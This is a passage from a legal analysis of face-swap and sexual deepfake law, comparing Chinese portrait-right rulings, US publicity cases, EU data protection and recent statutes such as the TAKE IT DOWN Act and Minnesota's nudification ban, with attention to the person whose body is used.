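Ana's practical option is to complain to the agency. Getty Images can ask customers for samples of their finished work and audit their records, which Ana can't do. It can also order customers to stop using a picture and destroy their copies if someone makes a claim for which Getty may be liable. Adobe has a similar power when it reasonably believes that someone may have a claim over a picture, and Shutterstock can remove content if it sees a business risk.

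These powers could let an agency stop an app maker without going to court, but none of them obliges the agency to act for Ana. Shutterstock says its legal team may resolve a breach by having the customer buy the correct licence. That would compensate the agency and the photographer, but Ana's body would stay in the app. Disputes under Getty's licence normally go to confidential arbitration, so Ana might never learn what happened.

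A breach could still help Ana in a lawsuit based on her own rights. The app maker would want to rely on her release, which protects people who get a licence through the photographer. Ana could answer that the app maker had no licence for this use, so the release doesn't protect it. The app maker would say that it was still a licensed customer, and that the release doesn't require customers to follow every term of the agency's contract. The 2008 form can be read either way. If Ana's reading is right, the template ban in the agency's licence would remove one of the app maker's best defences, even though she couldn't enforce the ban herself.

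## Do publicity and portrait rights protect a body whose face has been replaced?

Since Ana probably can't enforce the agency's licence, she needs a right of her own against the app maker. Publicity and portrait rights normally protect her only if people can identify her from the picture, and the app maker will say that nobody can, because the face in the composite is Ben's. Chinese courts have ruled on that argument, and a US federal appeals court has considered a similar case at an early stage.

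### Three Chinese rulings on face-swap templates

China's Civil Code defines a likeness as an external image by which people can identify a specific person. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, reproduces the relevant articles with its summary of a case from Chongqing. Article 1019 forbids anyone to make, use or publish someone's likeness without consent unless a law provides otherwise. This also applies to copyright owners, so owning the copyright in a portrait of Ana doesn't by itself allow a photographer to publish or distribute it.

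The Chongqing case concerned an app that let paying members use other people's photos for face swaps. Its operator had added pictures and videos of a person named Peng without asking. Peng sued for an apology and more than 50,000 yuan. On 19 May 2023 the Chongqing No. 1 Intermediate People's Court, as the court of final instance, held that the operator had infringed Peng's portrait right by using the material for profit. The court ordered an apology and 3,000 yuan in compensation. Under the ruling, if an operator denies responsibility because its app has left the app stores, judges can still consider whether people can get the app elsewhere, whether it receives updates and who collects the money.

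Two women, Liao and Wu, made popular short videos in ancient Chinese dress. A company turned the videos into templates, replacing the women's faces with other faces before users saw them, and charged users to add their own faces. The Beijing Internet Court found that the templates matched the originals in make-up, hairstyle, clothing, movement, lighting and camera transitions, but it rejected the portrait claim on 20 June 2024.

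China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* translates a summary of Liao's case that the court published later. The court held that a likeness centres on the face but can include unique body parts, a voice or highly recognisable movements. It excluded make-up, clothes and lighting because anyone can have them. It found that the company had not used Liao's likeness because the public would identify the person in the template as someone else.

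Liao won instead because the company had processed her personal information without her consent. To make the templates, it had collected videos that showed her face and used software to blend her features and expressions with another person's. The company argued that an outside firm had supplied the face-swapping technology, but the company itself had decided how to process the videos and to what extent, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. The videos were public, but they carried a clear notice that they were not licensed for use in paid software.

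The company had to apologise and pay 3,500 yuan, about $482. China Daily's *Face-swapping app fined for infringements* (2024) breaks this down into 2,500 yuan for the women's economic losses and 1,000 yuan for mental anguish. The money was compensation, although the headline calls it a fine. Neither side appealed.

The plaintiff in the Shanghai case was Chen, who had filmed 13 short videos of people in ancient costume. A company's mini-app let users put their own faces into them. The Jiading court held that the scenes, movements and other elements were still substantially similar to Chen's work, according to China Justice Observer's *SPC's 2024 Typical IP Cases Include AI Face-Swap Ruling* (2025). The company made money from advertising and memberships, and the court rejected its defences of fair use and neutral technology. Chen received 7,500 yuan, or about $1,040. China's Supreme People's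 Court later recognised the ruling as a benchmark case, according to the law firm CMS's *Anonymised individual v Anonymised applet developer, 29 April 2024* (2026).

| Court | Who sued | What the app offered | Right infringed | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chongqing, 2023 | Peng, the person pictured | Peng's own pictures and videos | Portrait right | Apology and 3,000 yuan |
| Beijing, 2024 | Liao and Wu, the people pictured | Their videos with other faces already added | Personal information rights, but not portrait right | Apology and 3,500 yuan |
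| Shanghai, 2024 | Chen, who filmed the videos | 13 of Chen's videos for face swapping | Copyright | 7,500 yuan |

### Are the rulings consistent?

The Chongqing and Beijing results are consistent if the portrait right depends on what the public sees. Peng's likeness appeared in the app, while Liao's face had been removed before anyone saw the templates.

The Chongqing court's reasoning is broader than this, though. It found an infringement because the operator had used pictures containing Peng's likeness for profit without consent. The Beijing company had also used videos containing Liao's likeness to make its templates, and article 1019 forbids using a likeness as well as publishing it. A court could have held that the company infringed her portrait right when it put her videos into the face-swapping software, but the Beijing court considered only the finished template when it decided the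 portrait claim.

An app that shows Ana's real picture in its menu therefore infringes her portrait right, but an app that first replaces her face with a stranger's does not, even though both offer users the same body. The personal information ruling covers much of what the portrait right leaves unprotected, but it depended on the videos showing the women's faces. If a template came from a clip of Ana filmed from behind, she would have to argue that her body or movements identified her.

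The Shanghai ruling doesn't contradict the Beijing one, because copyright protects the video, not the person in it. Scenes and movements weren't enough to make the Beijing templates a likeness of Liao, but they could make the Shanghai composites copies of Chen's work. If Chen had licensed the videos to the company, however, there would have been no copyright claim, and the people in the videos would have had no say in the license.

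Liao might also have had a claim over the effort that went into her videos. Sun Mingxi, a judge in her case, told reporters that using someone's make-up, styling and lighting without permission takes advantage of other people's labour (Global Times, *Beijing court rules 'face-swapping' app infringed on personal information*, 2024). The court left that claim for whoever holds the relevant rights to bring. A woman who plans and films her own videos may hold them, but Ana, who posed for someone else, probably doesn't.

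A source person and a photographer can also complain together. In March 2026, a model named Ma and a photographer objected to an AI-generated fantasy drama with more than 23 million views, alleging that it had copied the model's likeness and a make-up style the photographer had designed. Cao (2026) reports in *Face-off over AI dramas' illegal use of personality rights* that the platform took the series down and that the pair negotiated compensation for both portrait rights and copyright.

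The awards are small. Peng received less than 6% of the sum claimed, and a company with many paying members could treat such payments as a routine business expense. An order to stop using a template may matter more to the source person than the money.

### The Supreme People's Court's Opinion

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an Opinion with 24 provisions on disputes involving AI. The Opinion creates no new law but guides lower courts in applying existing law. Zhao says in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that such documents carry considerable practical authority.

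The Opinion keeps identification as the test for digital replicas. According to the Hong Kong news agency report *中國最高法發文明確AI換臉擬聲等案件裁判規則* (2026), courts should uphold a person's claim when someone has used AI without consent to generate a virtual image "that can identify" them. The phrase doesn't specify who must be able to identify the person, or whether they may compare the result with the original picture. A court could therefore follow the Beijing ruling and still reject a portrait claim by someone in Ana's position.

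The Opinion also lets victims ask for an injunction before a case ends. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) gives the example of someone whose altered face appears in false sexual claims. A court can order users to stop and platforms or AI companies to take measures to limit the damage. Ana could use this procedure only if she persuaded the court that the composite threatened one of her own personality rights.

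*China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026) reports that AI companies can avoid paying compensation if they promptly delete infringing content after receiving notice. Si Yanli, a court official, justified this by saying that companies can't foresee what users will enter or review every result. That justification makes sense for a selfie Ben uploads, but the app maker chose Ana's picture itself and could have checked her release before any user saw the picture.

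An earlier Beijing case supports this distinction. An accounting app let users create AI companions with the name and pictures of a public figure named He. According to the Beijing Internet Court's *Typical Cases Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the company's claim to be a neutral service provider failed because it had encouraged and organised the infringing material through its rules and algorithms. A company that prepares a catalogue of templates is at least as closely involved in the material its users make.

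The Opinion's guidance on public information covers training, but it could also matter here. According to Zhao, developers may generally train on lawfully public personal information within a reasonable scope, unless the person has expressly objected. If the processing significantly affects that person, developers need any consent the law requires. Courts should also consider what uses the person could reasonably have expected. If judges applied similar reasoning to material used as input, a notice like the one on Liao's videos would be strong evidence of an objection.

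#### The altered face of an actress

In March 2026 the Beijing Internet Court announced a ruling for an actress who found her likeness on a character in a 44-episode short drama. Two segments had used face swapping. The production company said the resemblance was a coincidence and that it had used only prompts such as "pretty journalist". Judge Zhao Qi held that a face can infringe even if it differs slightly from the original, provided the public recognises the person (Cao, 2026, *Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute*). Viewers had named the actress in comments.

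This ruling protects the person whose face appears, so it would help a celebrity whose face Ben put on Ana's body more than it would help Ana. Its treatment of evidence is more useful to her, because the judge held that the production company's account was unsupported when the company couldn't reproduce its process in court. If Ana recognised her own body and an app maker claimed that a model had invented it, she could ask the court to make the app maker show which picture it had started from.

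The court also held the streaming company liable for failing to review the drama, even though the company had bought the distribution rights. Some platforms have begun to demand evidence before a case reaches court. The platform Hongguo removed the AI series *Peach Blossom Hairpin* after models and fans of traditional dress accused it of copying faces, outfits and make-up. The producer hadn't sufficiently proved that it complied with the rules on facial imagery, and Hongguo barred it from uploading new work for 15 days.

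### *Young v. NeoCortext*

Kyland Young, a finalist on the American reality show *Big Brother*, found clips of himself in Reface, a face-swapping app. According to his lawyers' *Class Action Complaint* (Bursor & Fisher and Edelson, 2023), users could search a catalogue for a person they wanted to "become", upload a photo and receive a clip with their own face on that person's body. NeoCortext, the developer, said it had compiled the catalogue from GIF sites and from Google and Bing video.

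Free users received clips with the watermark "made with reface app", which they could remove by subscribing for $5.99 a week or $36.99 for life. Young says the watermarked clips were advertisements for the subscription, and that NeoCortext never asked or paid him for the use of his likeness in them. He sued in April 2023 for himself and other Californians who appeared in the app. California's Civil Code section 3344 prohibits knowingly using someone's name, photograph or likeness without their consent to advertise or sell something.

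In September 2023 the trial court refused to dismiss the case. NeoCortext appealed, relying on a California law that allows defendants to seek early dismissal of lawsuits over protected speech. In December 2024 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal in *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc.* (2024). At this stage the judges had to decide only whether Young's allegations, if true, could support his claim.

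NeoCortext argued that it hadn't knowingly used Young's likeness, but people could search its catalogue for specific individuals and find him. The judges considered this enough to infer that the company knew. They didn't decide whether section 3344 requires a company to know whose likeness it is using. If it does, an app that offers Ana as "woman in red dress" would have a better defence than one that lists her by name, and an app maker could benefit from never learning who she was.

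NeoCortext also argued that federal copyright law overrode Young's claim. Under the Copyright Act, people can't use state law to enforce rights equivalent to copyright, and Young didn't claim to own the *Big Brother* footage. The judges said his claim concerned his identity, not a work of authorship, because the watermarked clips allegedly used him to sell subscriptions.

So the watermark is important to Young's case. The same court held in *Maloney v. T3Media* (2017) that former college basketball players couldn't use publicity rights to stop a company licensing photographs of them for personal use. NeoCortext could argue that its paid clips, which have no watermark, are like those photographs. Young's lawyers say the paid version also trades on people's identities, but an app with no free previews would probably have a stronger copyright defence.

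The third dispute was over California's transformative use defence, which protects creative works that use a celebrity's likeness as raw material for something new, but not works that mainly depict the celebrity. NeoCortext could argue that replacing someone's face transforms the picture about as thoroughly as possible. The appeal judges thought a jury could disagree, because the clips still showed Young in the role that had made him famous.

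The trial court had compared Reface with an earlier case about a greeting card that placed Paris Hilton's head on a cartoon waitress's body. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the court considered the face swap less transformative. The card changed almost everything except Hilton's face, while Reface kept the original scene and replaced the face. This supports the view that a body in its original setting can still depict someone. But the reference to Young's famous role limits how much the comparison helps Ana, whose stock picture doesn't show her in a well-known role.

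The appeal decision is an unpublished memorandum, so it doesn't bind later courts. Bloomberg Law's *Novel AI Face-Swapping App Challenge Can Resume in Federal Court* (2024) reported that the decision sent the case back to the trial court. The judges didn't decide whether NeoCortext had broken the law, and they declined to consider a separate constitutional free-speech defence because NeoCortext had raised it too late.

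### Recognition without a face

Courts accepted that people can be identifiable without a visible face long before AI face swapping. *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts* (1984) concerned a photograph of a woman and her four-year-old daughter bathing naked in a stream, which later appeared in magazine advertisements for a product that supposedly removed cellulite. The photograph showed them from behind, with neither face visible, but the woman's husband recognised them in the advertisement.

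The mother and daughter sued under New York's privacy law, which prohibits using a person's portrait or picture for advertising without written consent. The advertisers argued that nobody could identify the pair and that the husband knew who they were only because he had been there. New York's highest court let the case go to a jury because hair, bone structure, body shape, stature and posture could be enough for someone who knew them to recognise them.

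The Cohen case is good authority for Ana if Ben's composite appears in an advertisement and shows her body clearly. Her sister's evidence could help her get to trial, and Ana wouldn't have to be famous. But the Cohen advertisement showed no face, so nothing in it contradicted the husband's identification. Ben's composite shows a different face, and the app maker would argue that a reasonable viewer would take the whole person to be Ben.

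In *Newcombe v. Adolf Coors* (1998), an artist's changes to a picture didn't defeat the claim. A beer advertisement showed a drawing of an old-time baseball game, based on a newspaper photograph of Don Newcombe, a pitcher and recovering alcoholic. The artist had changed the uniform and the background, and the pitcher's facial features weren't recognisable. Newcombe said he, his family, friends and former teammates had recognised him at once from his stance.

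The Ninth Circuit held that a jury should decide whether he was readily identifiable. The drawing had the same stance, proportions and shape as the photograph, and there was no evidence that any other pitcher stood that way. The same reasoning could apply to pose conditioning, but the case suggests that protection for a pose is likely to be narrow. It could cover a dancer's signature movement, but not Ana's pose of standing with one hand on her hip.

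In the 1979 goalkeeper case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered an advertising photograph that showed a professional footballer from behind. German law requires a person's consent before anyone distributes their portrait, subject to exceptions. The court accepted that build, posture and haircut could identify the goalkeeper. In German courts, it can be enough that a person has good reason to think acquaintances might recognise them, even if the general public would not.

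The Beijing court's reference to unique body parts and recognisable movements could support similar arguments. Another of its cases shows that context can also help identify someone. A man named Sun used AI to turn the profile photo of Cheng, a fellow member of a photography chat group, into a revealing cartoon. The court found that group members could recognise Cheng from the face shape, pose, styling and surrounding conversation taken together. If Ben posted his composite in a group where people had just been discussing Ana's pictures, they might identify her even though strangers couldn't.

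Sun also privately sent Cheng pictures with exposed breasts, wooden legs and in some cases three arms. The court found that these violated human dignity, without relying on damage to Cheng's reputation. A source person who receives a degrading composite of herself could make a similar argument. She would still have to prove where the picture came from, which was easy for Cheng because Sun had sent the pictures and the profile photo was available for comparison.

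### When a faceless body is personal data in the EU

European data protection law can apply even if a portrait claim fails. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Someone can be identifiable indirectly, including through physical characteristics, even if their face isn't visible. Whether they are identifiable depends on all the means that the company or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them, considering the cost, the time required and the available technology.

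Whether a picture is personal data can change while a single composite is being made. When the app maker opens Ana's photograph, her face is still in it, so the photograph is almost certainly personal data and replacing the face counts as processing. The finished template probably remains personal data for the app maker if the app maker has kept the original or the agency's picture number, since either could lead back to her. For a stranger who sees only Ben's composite, the answer depends on what remains of Ana's photograph. A distinctive tattoo or an image search that finds the original might identify her. A plain skeleton of a common pose probably wouldn't, although recordings of movement can identify people, as the gait experiments found.

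The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. Data with names replaced by codes isn't automatically personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to find out whose it is. But an organisation that collects data from people must tell them who will receive it, even if those recipients can't identify them. An app maker therefore still has its own duties even if its users don't know who Ana is.

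Under the GDPR, a company can process Ana's personal data without her consent if it has another legal basis, such as legitimate interests that her own interests don't override. She could then object, and the company would have to stop unless it showed compelling grounds to continue. If it relies on her consent instead, she has the right to withdraw it at any time, even if she signed an "irrevocable" model release.

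Ben may be outside the GDPR if he makes the composite for purely personal use, but that exemption doesn't cover the app maker that supplies the template. The EU approach has an advantage over the Beijing ruling because it covers some templates that never showed a face, but it doesn't apply when nobody has a realistic means of identifying the person.

### Recognisability or a right over any use of one's body

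There are good reasons to require recognition. Publicity rights largely protect the value of a person's identity, and a composite that nobody connects with Ana can't make people think she endorses a product. A recognition test also prevents people from claiming rights over ordinary poses and common body shapes. Without it, a filmmaker who reused a distant figure from an old photograph might need to find that person, even if no viewer could tell who it was.

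Ruan (2026), in *Determining Identifiability of Portraits in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Chinese courts have too much discretion because they weigh all the features of an image together. Under Ruan's proposal, the test, including who must recognise the person, would depend on the interest at stake. For dignity, it would be enough that the person recognises herself. For identity, people who know her would need to be confident that the picture can only be of her. For commercial interests, the general public would need to recognise her immediately, without comparing the new picture with the original.

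Under this scheme, Ana could object to a pornographic composite even if only she recognised her body. She could object to a composite that misrepresented who she was if her friends were sure it showed her. She would probably lose a purely commercial claim against the app maker, because the public has never heard of her.

The test for dignity is clearly better than requiring public recognition, because a person can suffer from seeing her own body in pornography even if no one else recognizes it. But it makes proof harder, because she could be mistaken in thinking the body is hers. A court would need the original picture or the company's records as well as Ana's word.

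Ruan's commercial test is more questionable. It fits a celebrity endorsement, where a company pays for a famous identity. But the company in the Liao case evidently valued the women's performances even after removing their faces. The court in *Cohen* also allowed a commercial claim on the evidence of a close relative. Copyright or competition law could protect people who make their own videos, but not a model who has only posed.

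A stronger alternative would give people a right against the use of their body in a template, even if no one could recognise them in the result. The claim would depend on what the app maker put into the tool, not on the tool's settings or on later advances in recognition software. Benn argues that an edited photograph of someone is still a photograph of them, which offers a moral basis for such a right, at least for sexual images.

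This right, like Benn's argument, could reach too far. If any use of a picture counted, people could sue over a pose skeleton extracted from a crowd scene, and artists and journalists would face claims over work that revealed nothing about anyone. A legislature could limit the right to templates that keep a substantial part of the person's body or performance. Courts would then have to decide what is substantial, but they already make comparable judgements in copyright cases such as Chen's.

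That limit would leave ordinary face-swap apps covered, and the difficulty of drawing a line elsewhere is a weak reason to deny Ana any claim in those cases. Recognition could still affect the remedy, since a composite may do her more damage if her employer recognises her in it than if only she does.

In the United States, copyright law would be a further obstacle to such a right. Young's claim survived the copyright defence because it concerned his identity. If a state let Ana stop the use of her photograph even when it didn't identify her, app makers would argue that the state had simply given her a copyright in someone else's picture. A law against putting her body into a sexual scene would be easier to defend against that argument, because it would protect her from a particular harm and not just from copying.

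## Do deepfake laws count the person whose body was used as a victim?

Legislators were thinking of the person whose face appears when they wrote most laws against sexual deepfakes, and the rights of the person whose body appears often depend on a single definition in the law.

Suppose Ben uploads a photo of his colleague Clara to an app, which puts her face on a performer's body in a clip from an adult film. Ben posts the result online. Neither Clara nor the performer agreed to it.

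### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate pictures of an "identifiable individual" online, including realistic fakes. An identifiable individual is someone who appears at least partly in the picture and whose face, likeness or other distinguishing characteristic is shown in connection with it. The Act's examples include "a unique birthmark or other recognizable feature", so a distinctive tattoo should be enough. The performer could therefore be identifiable by her tattoo even though the face is Clara's, but she may not be if the tool has removed the tattoo.

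Even then, the criminal offences don't fit the performer's case well. The offence for fakes requires that the picture look to a reasonable person like an authentic picture of the individual, and this one looks like an authentic video of Clara. A separate offence for authentic pictures seems to fit better, since the footage of the performer's body is real. But it applies only if whoever obtained or made the picture had reason to know that the performer expected privacy.

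Both offences also exclude anything the person voluntarily exposed "in a public or commercial setting". *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the Act in theory exempts consensually made pornography. That is reasonable when someone reposts a film the performer agreed to release, but harder to justify when someone has used her performance to abuse another woman. If Ben had taken the body from a former girlfriend's private video, her case would be stronger, provided something in the clip identified her and its publication caused or was meant to cause harm.

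The Act's removal procedure is more useful to the performer. An identifiable person can ask a platform to remove an intimate picture that includes a depiction of her if someone published it without her consent. This part of the Act doesn't repeat the exclusion for commercial settings. A performer identifiable by a visible birthmark can therefore argue that the platform must remove the clip, even if publishing it was no crime against her.

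Platforms have had to offer this procedure since 19 May 2026, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. The performer, or someone she authorises, must send a signed written request that identifies the clip, gives contact details and states in good faith that she didn't consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the clip and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. If Ben put a third woman's face on the same body, the new clip wouldn't be identical, so the performer would have to find it and send another request.

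A platform that doubts her claim still has good reason to remove the clip, because the Act protects good-faith removals even if the clip turns out to be lawful. If the platform ignores her, the Federal Trade Commission can act against it, but the Act doesn't let her sue the platform herself. The Act also doesn't require platforms to publish figures on removal requests. Such figures could show whether people in her position use the procedure.

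The app that made the clip may have no such duty. The removal rules mainly cover services that host users' material, and they generally exclude services consisting mostly of content the provider selected. An app with its own catalogue of templates could fall outside the rules unless it regularly publishes nonconsensual intimate material. The performer could then get Ben's post removed from a social network while the app kept offering her body as a template to other users.

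Another federal bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. The version the U.S. Senate passed covers pictures that falsely represent either the person or the content that makes the picture intimate. But the picture must also be indistinguishable from an authentic picture of that person, so the performer whose body was used faces the same difficulty as under the criminal law.

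### California's change of definition

The California Legislature's original law on sexual deepfakes, *Depiction of individual using digital or electronic technology* (2019), came closer to covering the performer. It added section 1708.86 to the Civil Code, letting a "depicted individual" sue. That term included anyone who appeared to be performing in an "altered depiction", meaning a performance she had actually given that someone later altered. The performer fits that description well, although Ben could argue that she no longer "appears" in the clip once Clara's face has replaced hers.

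The California Legislature's *Deepfake pornography* (2025), known as AB 621, removed the term "altered depiction". It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill establishing civil liability for non-consensual digitised sexually explicit material*. A depicted individual is now anyone "portrayed in sexually explicit material", which seems to include the performer whose body was used.

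But the law applies only to material made or substantially altered through "digitization", which has a narrower definition. It means realistically presenting "the nude body parts of another human being" or computer-generated body parts as the depicted individual's own, or showing the depicted individual in sexual conduct that never happened. Here Clara is the depicted individual and the performer is "another human being". The performer would have a better claim if the tool showed her body doing something she hadn't done in the film.

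The performer could argue that the clip is digitized because of what it does to Clara, and that it also portrays the performer. But the more natural reading is that the depicted individual must be the same person throughout. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Deepfake pornography* (2025), an analysis of the bill, quotes a description of faces placed on "another woman's body" but doesn't discuss harm to that other woman. The analysis lists the old and new definitions without explaining the change, so legislators may not have noticed what the performer stood to lose.

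The consent rules are much stricter than those in an ordinary model release. The depicted individual must knowingly and voluntarily sign a plain-language agreement that generally describes the sexual material and the work it will appear in. She can withdraw in writing within three business days, unless she had at least 72 hours to review the agreement or her lawyer, agent or manager approved it in writing. Ana's 2008 release would not meet these rules because it describes no such material. Even if the rules covered source people, the withdrawal period would usually end before anyone made a composite they could object to.

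A service whose primary purpose is making sexual deepfakes must produce the depicted individual's express written consent, or the court will presume that it knew she hadn't agreed. Companies that help keep such a service running can also become liable if they continue for 30 days after receiving sufficient evidence of violations. Public prosecutors can sue without proving actual harm. If a prosecutor shut down the app on Clara's behalf, the performer's clip would be taken down too, but the performer couldn't demand this herself.

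### Likeness bills and laws outside the United States

None of these laws covers Ben's ordinary composite, with his own face on Ana's clothed body. A law on digital replicas might. The NO FAKES bill, introduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a federal right in a person's voice and visual likeness. Much like California's old definition, it would cover altered versions of recordings in which the person really appeared, but the result must be "readily identifiable" as that person, so Ana would again need someone to recognise her without her face.

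In *Deepfakes in Domestic and International Perspective*, Ginsburg and Austin (2025) criticise the bill for showing little concern for less well-known victims. They also explain that copyright is a poor substitute because even a woman who films herself may have permitted this kind of reuse by accepting TikTok's terms of service, which let the company authorise others to use her video.

In 2025, Denmark's government proposed giving people a right against realistic digital imitations of their physical characteristics. This right fits the case of a celebrity whose face an AI model has copied. It less clearly covers the person whose body appears in a face swap, because the swap reuses a real photograph of that body instead of imitating it.

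The law in England and Wales has better wording for a source person. Section 66B of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 makes it an offence to share a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state without that person's consent. Ben's clip appears to show Clara and does show the performer. The law exempts material that the person had already agreed to make public, but the performer could answer that she agreed to the release of a different film. A newer offence, which Parliament created in 2025, fits Clara better than the performer because it covers making an image that appears to show someone in an intimate state.

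A 2024 EU directive also treats real and altered material separately. By June 2027, member states must criminalise publishing intimate pictures of someone without consent, and publishing altered material that makes someone appear to engage in sexual activity. Both offences require that the conduct is likely to cause that person serious harm. The first could cover the performer and the second covers Clara, although much will depend on how each country writes the directive into its own law.

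### Disclosure without consent

Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, as Ginsburg and Austin quote it, anyone who deploys an AI system to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial or manipulated. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, they need only disclose this in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Act doesn't count purely personal, non-professional use as deployment, so the duty would apply to an advertiser but often not to Ben.

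The labelling duty is meant to stop viewers from mistaking the content for an authentic record. An advertiser meets it by labelling a composite, even if Ana never consented, and must add the label even with everyone's written consent. A label may even make Ana's position worse, because viewers who read that a picture is artificial may assume nobody posed for it.

Laws on sexual deepfakes show why disclosure can't replace consent. In California, a disclaimer that the depicted individual didn't take part is no defence. Under the Senate's version of the DEFIANCE Act, a labelled fake still counts as a fake. A label doesn't stop Clara's colleagues from seeing her depicted naked or keep the performer's body from being displayed.

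### The Minnesota lawsuit

The Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology* regulates tools instead of the people who post pictures. It prohibits the owner of a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person. Nudifying means adding an intimate part that wasn't in the original picture, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe it belonged to the person pictured. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful use. Services that require substantial skill from the user are exempt.

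Under this law, a person is identifiable even if she is the only one who recognises herself, which is the test Ruan proposes for injuries to dignity. But the service has nudified Clara rather than the performer, because the performer was already naked in the original film and viewers would think the body was Clara's.

Even so, the performer may be able to sue. The law gives that right to "an individual depicted in an image or video that was nudified", and doesn't limit it to the identifiable person. She could argue that the service nudified Clara's picture and that the resulting video depicts her as well as Clara. A court might decide that legislators meant only people in Clara's position. If the court agreed with the performer, she could seek up to three times her actual damages.

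No court has ruled on that argument, and the law is on hold. On 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the image generator Grok Imagine, sued to block it. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, reports that a federal judge refused to block the law on 31 July and again on 4 September. The second ruling relied on xAI's delay and the state's interest in preventing harm.

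On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the law while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), citing CBS, reports that the one-sentence order gave no reasons. The order therefore doesn't show which of xAI's arguments persuaded the judges.

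#### The free-speech objection

xAI argues that the law restricts far more speech than it needs to. Masnick and Moody, in *Nudification stories*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, quote its complaint that the law has no requirements about consent, intent or dissemination. It also has no exemption for art, medicine or politics. The law's definition of intimate parts even includes the inner thigh. Kathryn Tewson, a critic of both Musk and AI tools, points out that Grok would break the law if she uploaded a photo of herself in a sundress and asked to see herself in a bikini.

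Minnesota already had a model for a narrower law in its ban on sharing intimate pictures without consent. The state's Supreme Court upheld that ban in *State v. Casillas* (2020), partly because the law required intent and lack of consent and had exemptions for protected speech. Minnesota's election deepfake law also applies only when the person depicted hasn't consented, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026).

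Another objection is that a company can be liable without knowing what a user has done. In *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, Constantin (2026) reports that the US Justice Department took no position on blocking the law but warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. In *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) writes that the appeal may settle what state of mind the Constitution requires before an AI company is liable. If the company must know that a particular person didn't consent, performers could find it very hard to sue, because app makers often don't know whose body a template shows.

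#### The state's reply

Minnesota argues in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that it is regulating a product feature, not anyone's ideas. People can still make the same picture in Photoshop, and obvious parody is legal because nobody would believe it. The state says the injury occurs when the tool makes the picture, so laws about sharing come too late. Those laws also depend on someone finding the picture and identifying its maker, and more than half of victims don't know who made it.

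The state adds that xAI can switch the feature off selectively. It also cites the company's own figures for 2026, including 50,000 suspended accounts and more than 70,000 reports to the US centre for missing and exploited children. These figures are good evidence that xAI's existing rules haven't prevented serious abuse, but they don't show how many lawful pictures the ban would also block.

Minnesota's reply on parody is convincing for images that are clearly fake, but its reply on consent is weaker. The state says an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, but that doesn't explain why it must stop her from altering a photo she already has. An exception for consensual pictures would address Tewson's example and bring the law closer to the one upheld in *Casillas*.

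Legislators would have to specify whose consent a composite requires. If Clara wanted to see her face on the performer's body, her consent would remove the objection on her behalf but not on the performer's. Requiring both women's consent would narrow the exception but still let adults alter pictures of themselves.

### Who each law protects

In this table, Ben's clip is sexual and realistic, and neither woman consented. The last three rows also apply to material that isn't sexual.

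| Law or bill | Clara, whose face appears | The performer, whose body appears |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal offences | Protected if publication causes or is meant to cause harm | Probably not, because she appeared in a commercial film |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal | Protected | Protected if a birthmark or other feature identifies her |
| DEFIANCE Act, Senate version | Would be protected | Probably not |
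| California, section 1708.86 | Protected | Probably not, unless the clip shows her in new sexual conduct |
| Minnesota's nudification law, on hold | Protected if in force | Arguable, as an "individual depicted" |
| England and Wales, sharing offence | Protected | Arguable, because the clip shows her body |
| EU directive of 2024 | Protected if serious harm is likely | Arguable, with the same condition |
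| NO FAKES bill, 2025 version | Would be protected | Only if she is readily identifiable |
| Denmark's 2025 proposal | Would be protected | Uncertain, because her body isn't an imitation |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | A label for viewers, but no consent requirement | The same |

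## What does the person who uploads a photo risk?

Ben takes risks when he uploads a photo, though deepfake laws mostly treat him as someone who might harm other people. The app maker receives the photo and usually measures his face. If he publishes the composite, he may also have to answer for a template he knows nothing about.

### What happens to the selfie

After Ben chooses a photo, the face-swapping app Reface finds the face in it and turns that face into numbers, which Reface calls "face embeddings" and describes as "unique for every face". The model's encoder converts Ben's face into a numerical form, and its decoder uses that to draw the new face. Reface keeps the photo and the embeddings for 48 hours so it can reuse them if Ben asks for another swap.

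AI portrait apps may also train a model on a user's photos. Prisma Labs' *Lensa AI Privacy Policy* (2025) describes this process for Magic Avatars, a feature of its app Lensa. The user uploads about five photos. Prisma Labs copies Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, onto servers it rents from Amazon and retrains that copy on the photos. It uses the retrained copy only for that user's portraits, then deletes it along with the photos and face data.

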